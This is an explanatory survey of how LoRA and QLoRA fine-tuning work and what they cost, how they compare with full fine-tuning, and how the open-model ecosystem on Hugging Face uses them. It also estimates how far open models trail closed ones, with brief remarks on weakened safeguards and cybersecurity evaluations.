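To train a model, software runs it on an example, measures the error in its predictions, and works backwards through the layers to calculate a gradient for each weight. The gradient is a number that shows which way to adjust the weight and how strongly the error would respond. A program called an optimizer then adjusts the weights. The most common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to choose the size of each adjustment.

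All these numbers take up memory. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, work out the total for a 7B model with each number stored in four bytes:

| What the software stores | Bytes per weight | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4 | 28 GB |
| Gradients | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | 56 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

Running the same model at 16 bits takes 14 GB, an eighth as much. Training at lower precision reduces the total but keeps the proportions the same. For a model with about 2 billion weights, Red Hat (2026) shows 5 GB for weights, 5 GB for gradients and 10 GB for the optimizer. Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results kept for the backward pass. These grow with the length of the examples and the number processed at once (the batch size).

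### How LoRA works

LoRA avoids most of this cost by leaving the original weights alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed adding a correction to each table of weights, or matrix, and training only the correction:

W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

W is the original matrix. B is tall and thin, with r columns, and A is short and wide, with r rows. The number r is the adapter's rank, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so the product BA is zero and training begins from exactly the original model.

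A rank of 1 shows what the method gives up. Suppose B is the column (2, 1, −1) and A is the row (0.1, 0, 0.3). Their product is a full 3 × 3 table:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |

Six trained numbers produce nine changes, but every row is a multiple of the same row, so the nine can't vary independently. A rank-16 adapter adds up 16 such tables, which allows more varied changes. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a new task needs only simple changes of this kind.

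The saving is much greater for matrices of realistic size. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the original. The software needs gradients and optimizer averages only for the weights in B and A. If an adapter for a 7B model has 1% as many weights as the model, Biderman and colleagues' arithmetic gives 14 GB for the fixed weights at 16 bits plus 1.12 GB for everything to do with the adapter, a total of 15.12 GB.

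Actual savings are smaller, because LoRA still has to keep activations in memory. In the same researchers' measurements on data-centre processors, LoRA reduced peak memory by about 40% with small batches but only about 15% with larger ones.

LoRA also reduces the arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 article *LoRA Without Regret* counts three multiplications per weight for each token in full fine-tuning, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. LoRA skips the one that computes gradients for the original weights, so for the matrix above it needs 67% as many multiplications. But training isn't always faster. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 about 25% faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, while Biderman and colleagues processed about 15% fewer tokens per second with LoRA. Biderman's group attributes the slowdown to the extra calculations that an adapter adds,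 although better-optimised software might reduce it.

Adapter files can be very small. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

### QLoRA and the cost of a run

With LoRA, the fixed weights take up most of the remaining memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced them to 4 bits each. The software converts each layer's weights back to 16 bits when it uses that layer. Gradients pass through the rounded weights to the adapter, which stays at 16 bits and is the only part that changes. Because the adapter trains on top of the rounded model, it can make up for some of the rounding error.

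QLoRA's 4-bit format, NF4, spaces its 16 levels more closely near zero, where most weights lie, because weights roughly follow a bell curve. Like K-quants, QLoRA also quantizes the scales, which cuts their storage from 0.5 to 0.127 bits per weight and saves about 3 GB on a 65B model. When long examples cause a spike in memory use, the software moves the optimizer's averages to the computer's ordinary memory until the spike passes.

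Dettmers and colleagues reported that ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of the 65B Llama model needs more than 780 GB of GPU memory. Their method, QLoRA, reduced this to under 48 GB, so they could train the model on one professional graphics card in a day. They also trained a 33B model on a consumer card in less than 12 hours.

The method is still a standard choice for people with limited memory. In *FinLoRA* (2024), a project on financial language models, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B took 30.9 GB of memory with the fixed weights stored at 16 bits and 8.3 GB at 4 bits, which fits on many gaming cards. The smaller weights account for only 12 GB of the saving, so other settings probably also differed between the two runs.

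Loading a larger model can be harder than training it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts Qwen3-30B-A3B at about 18 GB during QLoRA training, which would leave some room on a 24 GB card. But the software makes the 4-bit version from the 16-bit one each time it starts, which briefly takes about 80 GB of disk space and memory. Unsloth, which also publishes training software, advises people who run out of graphics memory to process only one to three examples at a time.

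People can also rent the hardware. FinLoRA's *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis* gives a cost of about $15 for one fine-tuning run with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with $162 for a small Gemini model through Google's service and $312 for GPT-4o-mini. The $15 assumes a rate of $0.26 per GPU-hour, or roughly 60 GPU-hours. A GPU rented at $2 an hour would have to finish the job in under eight hours to cost the same.

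The training examples may take more effort to obtain than the hardware. NVIDIA suggests 100 to 1,000 prompt-and-reply pairs for LoRA or QLoRA, few enough for one person to write or check by hand.

### Merging as arithmetic

After training, the user can add (α ÷ r) × B × A to the original matrix. The merged model is the same size as the original and runs just as fast. Subtracting the same product restores the original weights, so a program can switch between tasks by subtracting one adapter's product and adding another's.

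People who train with QLoRA often merge the adapter into the 16-bit weights and then quantize the result to a 4-bit GGUF file. This rounds the weights differently from the NF4 version used in training, so the final file needs its own test.

Merging two fine-tuned models uses the same arithmetic. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), subtracted the base model from each fine-tuned one and added the differences together:

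merged = base + λ₁ × (model 1 − base) + λ₂ × (model 2 − base)

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in a version tuned for programming and 0.47 in one tuned for Ukrainian. The differences from the base are +0.06 and −0.03. With both multipliers (λ₁ and λ₂) at 1, the merged weight is 0.53. With both at 0.5, it is 0.515, the plain average of the two tuned models. Either way, the Ukrainian change cancels part of the programming change. Prateek Yadav and colleagues reduced such conflicts in *TIES-Merging* (2023) by discarding the smallest changes and, where the rest disagreed in direction, keeping only those in the direction with the larger total change.

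The models being merged normally need to come from the same base model. Two networks trained separately from scratch may use the same position in a matrix for unrelated purposes, and averaging them would usually ruin both. Even with related models, there is no way to tell from the formula whether the result will be good, so people who merge models try many combinations and test them.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

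Biderman and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-2-7B, after searching for the best learning rate for each. They trained some copies on questions with answers and others on much larger amounts of raw text, then tested them on GSM8K or on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. These are the best scores:

| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
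| Programming questions and answers, 73 million tokens | HumanEval | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics questions and answers, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| Python code, up to 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 20.3 | 29.3 |

LoRA matched full fine-tuning on questions and answers, the kind of data hobbyists usually have, but fell well short on raw text. Lower ranks did worse on programming. After four passes through the data, LoRA scored 41.7 at rank 64 and 35.8 at rank 16.

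Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that sells a fine-tuning service based on LoRA, argues that an adapter falls behind when the data contain more information than it can hold. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured that capacity in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters on sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. On a very small model, LoRA adapters held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight. Adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, held about 1.5 times as much as same-sized adapters on the attention layers.

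These figures explain the results on raw text. A rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama-2-7B has about 640 million weights, so it could hold at most about 2.2 billion bits. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that memorising ordinary text takes up to about one bit per token, so 20 billion tokens could need up to about 20 billion bits. But capacity doesn't explain the programming result. A rank-64 adapter has about 160 million weights and can hold at least 320 million bits, several times what 73 million tokens should need, yet it scored 8 points below the best full fine-tuning run.

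In experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if the adapter covered all the layers and the learning rate was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. With large batches, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at any rank. For supervised training, the company measured how well the models predicted text, not how many problems they solved, so it could have missed a gap like the one in programming. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for repeating the experiments with a free training library.

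Work from 2026 suggests that poor settings caused many of the differences between methods reported earlier. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine supposedly improved versions on models from 0.6B to 13B. With a suitable learning rate for each, all ten performed within 1% to 2% of one another. Fewer than 30% of the 64 earlier studies they examined had tuned the learning rate. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained models of 400 million weights to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points at conventional learning rates, but the gap closed on the one type of model for which they searched for the best rate for both methods. Hobbyists therefore have more to gain from trying several learning rates than from looking for a newer version of LoRA.

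### What a model loses

Training on one subject can damage a model's performance on others and weaken its safeguards. Biderman and colleagues measured the damage to performance with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4 and the rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9. Part of LoRA's advantage came from learning less. When trained on mathematics at rank 256, LoRA learned almost as much as full fine-tuning and also forgot almost as much.

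*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well. With high learning rates, though, LoRA could forget more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found that ordinary LoRA caused a substantial loss of the model's earlier abilities. Penalizing changes that would harm those abilities reduced the loss by about 4 percentage points. A hobbyist who doesn't test for the loss may not notice it.

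### A Ukrainian system on one old graphics card

*An End-to-End Ukrainian RAG for Local Deployment* (Trokhymovych, Oliinyk and Nyzhnyk, 2026) describes a system for answering questions about Ukrainian documents, which a university researcher and two independent researchers built and entered in a competition. For each question, the system had to choose one of six answers and name the document and page that supported it. It had to run offline on a single NVIDIA P100, a data-centre card from 2016, and finish within nine hours.

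The researchers started with MamayLM, a 12B model that another team had made from Google's Gemma 3 by further training on Ukrainian text and merging. The organisers supplied 461 questions about 41 documents. To get more, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model, write about 7,000 questions from individual pages on subjects such as the rules of sports and the uses of medicines. They trained a LoRA adapter first on these artificial questions and then on the real ones. The software counted errors only in the answer letter and page number, so the model wasn't trained to reproduce the questions.

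A separate search program found the relevant document and passed its three most promising pages to the model, which ran as a 4-bit GGUF file. The P100 could run the system but probably not train it, because the researchers trained with a version of the FlashAttention software that does not support a card that old.

The system came second, scoring 0.942 out of 1 on the main hidden test. Half the score came from the answers and half from the documents and pages, so the model must have chosen the right answer at least 88% of the time. The hidden documents covered a subject area that the supplied ones did not, so the model had learned more than facts about sports and medicines.

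The researchers give no score for MamayLM without the adapter, so it is unclear how much of this came from fine-tuning. The other team's training had already improved the model's Ukrainian, and the search program supplied the facts. The adapter may mainly have taught the model to reply with a letter and a page number.

Fine-tuned models don't always perform so well on new material. Alderete and colleagues' small fine-tuned models beat an untuned 8B model at labelling prompts like those in their training data. But they labelled 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful as unsafe, compared with 2% to 3% for the 8B model, a weakness that tests on familiar prompts alone would have missed.

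### Difficulties users describe

In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face, half of them about models that handle images or other media. Fine-tuning came up in 49 threads, about a fifth of them from people who needed help with the process itself.

One user used LoRA to teach an image-captioning model Chinese. The model wrote in Chinese, but none of its captions were accurate. Another wanted to fine-tune Llama 3.1 and found that online tutorials disagreed about how to format the examples. The format matters because an instruction-tuned model has been trained with particular markers around each message, and fine-tuning it with the wrong ones teaches it a pattern that chat software won't reproduce. Others ran into incompatible software or asked which version of a model to start from when teaching it Korean.

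People asked about fine-tuning mostly for small models. It made up 25% of the topics raised about Microsoft's 2.7B Phi-2, 12.5% for a 4B Gemma model and 4% for the 27B Gemma. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to hardware. Small models also do worse without extra training, so their users may have more reason to try it. The threads can't show how often fine-tuning fails, because people whose runs go smoothly have little reason to post.

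### Teaching a model new facts

Many people fine-tune a model hoping it will learn the contents of their documents. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested a simple form of this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They questioned Google's PaLM 2-M repeatedly to find out which facts it could recall, then trained copies on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

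The model learned the unknown facts slowly. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it had previously answered correctly. Its accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. The researchers suggest that such training teaches a model to state things that its existing knowledge doesn't support. Stopping training early prevented most of the damage, but mainly because the model had not yet learned most of the new facts.

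An adapter's capacity is not the main obstacle. At 2 bits per weight, a rank-16 adapter with 40 million weights could hold 80 million bits, or 10 MB. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) confirms that this capacity is finite but rises with rank, and suggests dividing a large body of knowledge among several small adapters. The Ukrainian team's approach is safer for documents that change or answers that need a page reference, because a search program can supply the text when someone asks a question.

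The method of training also determines whether a model learns a fact at all. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a program rewards the good ones. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the training data and trained the same adapter both ways. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed a secret correctly and so was almost never rewarded.

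### Imitating stronger models

In 2023 many hobbyists trained Llama on conversations with ChatGPT, hoping to copy its abilities cheaply, and early results looked impressive. Dettmers and colleagues instead trained their Guanaco models on conversations written by people. The largest reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a popular chat test graded by GPT-4. They found that about 9,000 good examples produced a better chatbot than 450,000 from a set of standard language tasks. But they concluded that the chat tests of the time could not be trusted to measure how good a model was.

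Arnav Gudibande and colleagues showed why in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of up to 13B parameters on ChatGPT's answers, and paid raters judged the imitations' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without becoming as accurate.

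In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues reported in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* that they had trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems, each with a long chain of reasoning written by a Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when software made the model continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped.

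DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model in the same way but with about 800,000 examples. The distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, the resulting model scored 47%.

These results are consistent with the advice of Gudibande and colleagues to concentrate on better base models, since Qwen2.5 had far more mathematics in its training than Llama did in 2023. The examples were also more useful, because a reasoning chain shows each step, including false starts and corrections, while a ChatGPT answer shows mostly the result. In a small-scale parallel, Alderete and colleagues found that training a LoRA model to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict improved its accuracy by 4 points, but training it to write an empty sentence of the same length didn't help.

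### Does fine-tuning add ability?

In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues turned a 65B Llama model into a capable assistant by fine-tuning it on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They proposed a strong form of the sceptical view, that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to answer in.

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as having an ability. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

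1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the 2% to 60%, the model will seem to a user to have learned a new skill, although it could already produce the answer.

Yang Yue and colleagues applied this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. The training had made good answers more likely without widening the range of problems the models could solve. Distilled models, by contrast, solved problems that their base models could not.

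Experiments with reinforcement learning give similar evidence. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model's answers at random, and its score on a standard test rose by about 21 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by about 29. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the gain had to come from something already in the model. The method failed on Llama and OLMo models.

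Thinking Machines Lab calculated that reinforcement learning can teach a model little directly. A reward for a right or wrong answer supplies at most about one bit, so training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. That could hold a useful habit, such as checking one's work, but not a mathematics textbook. In the lab's experiments, even a rank-1 adapter, with about 3 million weights, did as well as full fine-tuning.

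Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported an exception in *ProRL* (2025), where much longer reinforcement learning enabled a 1.5B model to solve some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. A model can build on each partial success, so after thousands of training steps it may solve problems well beyond its initial reach. Few hobbyists could afford a run that long.

Supervised training can add information to a model. Tan and colleagues attached adapters to a network with random weights, which had no abilities to bring out, and trained them to memorise random tokens. Once they let training adjust the strength of the network's output, an adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight, slightly more than on a pre-trained model. Memorising random tokens is not a skill, but the result shows that an adapter can do more than rearrange what the model already contains.

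The sceptical view therefore fits small datasets and short reinforcement learning runs much better than it fits distillation on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions. Most home projects are small, so their success depends heavily on the choice of base model. Before training, a hobbyist can roughly gauge the prospects by running the base model a hundred times on each of a few typical tasks. If it sometimes succeeds, a modest set of examples or rewards may make it reliable. If it never does, rewards alone will probably achieve little, and the training data will have to show it how to do the tasks.

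## What people build and share, and how far it trails closed models

The best evidence of how people use LoRA and quantization comes from Hugging Face, which keeps public records of uploaded models, and from forums where users discuss the results. The records contain hundreds of thousands of derivatives, most of which nobody has built on. People mostly use a few popular models, often in copies compressed by someone other than the developer. The best open models trail the best closed ones by months, though the gap depends on the hardware and the test.

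### Fine-tunes, adapters, quantized copies and merges

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from and say how they changed it. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these labels to link 1.86 million models into family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct derivatives, five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own.

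Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected 2,556,240 records on 3 February 2026. They found a valid link to a parent for 750,495 of them and, after removing faulty links, counted these derivatives:

| Type of derivative | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 270,177 | 41% |
| Fine-tunes | 243,502 | 37% |
| Quantized copies | 124,908 | 19% |
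| Merges | 14,455 | 2% |

The shares are approximate because some models seem to count under more than one type. The records also cover the whole site, not just language models. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, so many of the adapters probably teach an image generator a visual style. The "merge" label also covers more than averaging the weights of two related models. Wei and colleagues' example of a merge is an NVIDIA model that joins an image encoder to a Qwen language model.

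Both companies and hobbyists make derivatives of open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes Antares 1B, a small IBM model that Cisco trained further for cybersecurity work. Raschka also describes BTL-3, a rank-32 LoRA adapter for Qwen3.6-27B, intended for coding agents and tool use.

### A few models account for most downloads

Upload counts are a poor measure of how much people use models, so Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Some of them work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to its internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads.

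Over five years, only 2,875 different models appeared in the weekly lists of the 200 most downloaded. These were about 0.15% of the models on the site, and they accounted for half of all downloads.

Derivatives are similarly concentrated. Wei and colleagues found that the number of direct derivatives per model roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 1.92. This implies that about one in eight models with at least five derivatives has at least 50, and about one in eight of those has at least 500. Only about one derivative in 20 has a recorded derivative of its own.

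For those 29,286 models, the researchers asked whether people had switched to the derivative or kept building on its parent. They counted new models over the following 90 days:

index = (built on the derivative only − built on the parent only) ÷ (built on either or both)

The index runs from −1, when everyone keeps building on the parent model, to +1, when everyone switches to the new one. The average was −0.53, with the largest cluster near −1. Fine-tunes scored highest and adapters lowest. But the index partly measures the parent's popularity. If a Qwen model gains 500 derivatives in 90 days and one of its fine-tunes gains 10, the fine-tune scores (10 − 500) ÷ 510 = −0.96, even though it did better than most fine-tunes, which never gain any derivatives.

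Many users get their models from intermediaries. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, lmstudio-community had the most downloads of any account. It repackages other developers' models for a desktop program called LM Studio, and had 16.4% of those downloads, more than DeepSeek and Qwen together. Longpre and colleagues calculate that three such accounts supplied over 22%. People who get a model this way depend on the intermediary's choice of quantization method, which the original developer does not control.

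In Longpre and colleagues' sample of the most popular models, quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, while merged models fell from 3.8% to 1.3%. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% before 2023 to 37% in 2025, and individuals' share rose from 17% to 39%. These shares depend on whether researchers credit a download of a quantized Qwen model, for example, to the person who quantized it or to Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues do each in different parts of their analysis.

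The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had only 406 million, because a few very large models raised the average. Models of the median size mostly do tasks such as classifying text or helping a search program find documents, rather than chatting. Text generation accounted for about a fifth of downloads in the sample, slightly less than image generation.

### What changes between parent and child

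Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent models and their derivatives, and found that the licences differed in 15% of pairs. Most changes were from restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. Gemma's licence requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on its terms, and forbids some uses, including sexual chatbots. The Apache and MIT licences have no such conditions, so many of the changes may breach the original terms.

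Laufer and colleagues infer that pressure to be open influences developers more than fear of legal action does. Carelessness could also explain the pattern, for instance if training software fills in a default licence and nobody corrects it. Either way, the next person to download the model may never see the developer's conditions.

Derivatives also list fewer languages than their parents and increasingly list only English. These lists may leave out languages that the models can still use. For example, someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English examples may list only English, although the model can probably still write French.

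Derivatives are also less well documented than their parents. A third of all models have no model card, the page that describes a model's uses and performance. A derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". The missing information matters because a modified model may behave in ways the original developer never tested.

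In their metadata, two fine-tunes of the same model tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Laufer and colleagues think this reflects shared pressures on the people who make them. But many of those people use the same training software, and if it generates similar tags and model cards for everyone, that could explain much of the resemblance.

The task label changes in 23% of cases, often when someone turns a general model into a classifier. Adding image input is much rarer. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same data to trace models that handle both images and text. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-generating models, only 50 (0.2%) carried an image-and-text label. Almost 95% of the fine-tunes with that label came from parent models that already had it. Adding vision takes new components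 and many images paired with text, which is more than most home projects attempt. The finding also fits the evidence that small fine-tuning runs mostly draw on what the base model can already do.

### What the records miss

About 70% of the records Wei and colleagues collected had no valid link to a parent model. Some of these are base models, but others are probably derivatives whose makers left the field blank. Cebrian found no recorded parent for about 60% of the image-and-text models, although many such models contain an existing language model. Hugging Face's records also don't link successive versions from the same developer, such as Qwen2 and Qwen3.

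Automated uploads and downloads inflate the numbers. The site gained almost 700,000 models between July 2025 and February 2026, or about 100,000 a month, and programs probably uploaded many of them at the end of routine training runs. Downloads are inflated too. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, which runs models on servers, download a small, old Meta model each time they run. To reduce this problem, Longpre and colleagues based many of their results on downloads in a model's first year, before automated downloads can far outnumber the rest.

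Private use is the largest gap in the data. Hugging Face can count downloads, but it can't tell whether anyone runs the model, and it has no record of adapters people keep at home or files they share elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues' history also omits models that were no longer public when they collected the data. This can affect counts of models with their safeguards removed, because hosts sometimes delete them.

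### Why people run their own models

Lee and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA to find out why people run a weaker model on their own machines when a better one is available online. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, and used software to sort the posts into 56 topics. They selected the posts with the most comments from the 23 most relevant topics, and one researcher coded a final sample of 134 posts (the paper also gives this figure as 124). The 5,647 people in these threads made up about 9% of the forum's commenters. The study can therefore show that certain motives exist, but not how common they are.

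Besides cheap experiments, members wanted reliability, privacy and fewer refusals. One member's project stopped working when a provider changed its model, and another member got wildly different answers to the same prompt. A member who used language models in therapy had to keep patients' information confidential. A critic of refusals compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut", and members used fine-tunes with fewer restrictions for horror stories and erotic role-play.

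The main deterrents were difficulty and weaker performance. Members complained about complicated installation and software scattered across many GitHub projects, and one asked why running a model should be harder than running Firefox. Lee and colleagues report complaints that open models were weaker on languages and cultures outside the English-speaking world. For very long texts, some members found online services cheaper than their own machines. Hardware costs probably put off more people than the study suggests, because the researchers excluded posts about specific consumer hardware, and people who couldn't afford a suitable computer had little reason to join the forum.

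### How volunteers complete each other's work

Members often post something useful but unfinished, and others point out what it lacks. Besides scaling up WizardVicunaLM, members added their own measurements to one person's comparison of 8-, 6-, 5- and 4-bit models. The developer of PocketPal, an app for running models on phones, published its code after other members showed interest. A discussion about how to judge systems that answer questions from documents led one member to write AutoRAG, a program that helps build and evaluate such systems.

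Members also check each other's claims. When someone posted impressive benchmark scores, experienced users asked whether the poster had chosen the tests selectively, or reported that the model had failed their own tests. The poster usually responded with new tests or an improved model.

Because the study selected the busiest threads, it mostly covers projects that attracted attention. Such projects appear to be unusual, since about 95% of derivatives on Hugging Face have no recorded successor.

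### The lag on one gaming card

Researchers often express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the number of months between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model to reach its score. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models that can run on a single gaming graphics card trailed the best closed models by 6 to 12 months.

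Epoch first worked out the largest model that each graphics card could hold at about 4 bits per weight, with room for 8,000 tokens of text. The limit was about 28B parameters for NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and 40B for its RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. Epoch then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best models within these limits and another to the scores of the best closed models, and measured the average gap between the lines in months.

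| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers | 12.4 months |

In late October 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, had no newer estimate for gaming cards. On LM Arena, the small models had been gaining 125 rating points a year, compared with 80 for the closed ones, but that trend may not have continued.

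Two of Epoch's assumptions make the lag look shorter than it is in practice. The size limits assume quantized models, but the benchmark scores come from sources that usually test models at higher precision. Epoch also assumes 8,000 tokens of text, but some models that reason at length write 20,000 tokens per answer. Epoch estimates that this would increase the KV cache from about 6.6 to 15 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte). On an RTX 5090, that would lower the model size limit from 40B to about 25B parameters. Newer designs have eased this problem. Qwen3.6-27B needs only about 1.3 GB for a cache of that length.

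Epoch also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. For Microsoft's Phi 4, a 15B model from December 2024, the estimated lag depends heavily on the measure. Its score of 57.5 on GPQA Diamond fell between those of closed models from June and September 2024, which implies a lag of less than six months. But its LM Arena rating of 1,258 was below the 1,275 of GPT-4 from June 2023, which implies a lag of at least about 18 months.

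Tuning could explain this difference, because a developer can prepare a model for science exams more easily than for the questions thousands of users ask. But LM Arena voters may also have disliked Phi 4's style. Outsiders would need the training data to tell which explanation is right, and they rarely have it. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with available training data fell from 79% of downloads before 2023 to 40% in 2025.

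### The lag for open models of any size

People with access to a server can run much larger models, and the best of these have stayed closer to the frontier. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, and has a separate index for cybersecurity. It has published these estimates of the lag:

| Date of estimate | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months | Epoch AI |
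| May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Epoch's cybersecurity index | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

Estimates of how far a model trails closed models can vary with the test used. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used Artificial Analysis scores to match it with GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months.

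Open models' lag behind closed ones has also varied over time. In yaroslavvb's data it ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3. *What comes next with open models*, from Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, puts the lag at 6 to 18 months at all times. But Interconnects later predicted that Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, would be the closest an open model had come to the frontier since DeepSeek-R1.

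A lag measured in months also depends on how fast closed models are improving, since the same difference in ability takes less time to cover when progress is fast. On Epoch's index, the gap between open and closed models was about 7 points in October 2025 and 8 points in the 2026 estimate. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which a user could well notice on difficult work.

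### Cybersecurity and the Firefox test

Government testers have followed the lag in cybersecurity closely, because the same skills can help people repair software or attack it. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Its US counterpart, CAISI, found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, but also found the model significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

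Epoch's estimate of six to seven months is for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. Further training of a finished base can therefore add much practical skill, although a laboratory can afford far more of it than a hobbyist. Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that the company had delayed releasing the weights while it completed safety work.

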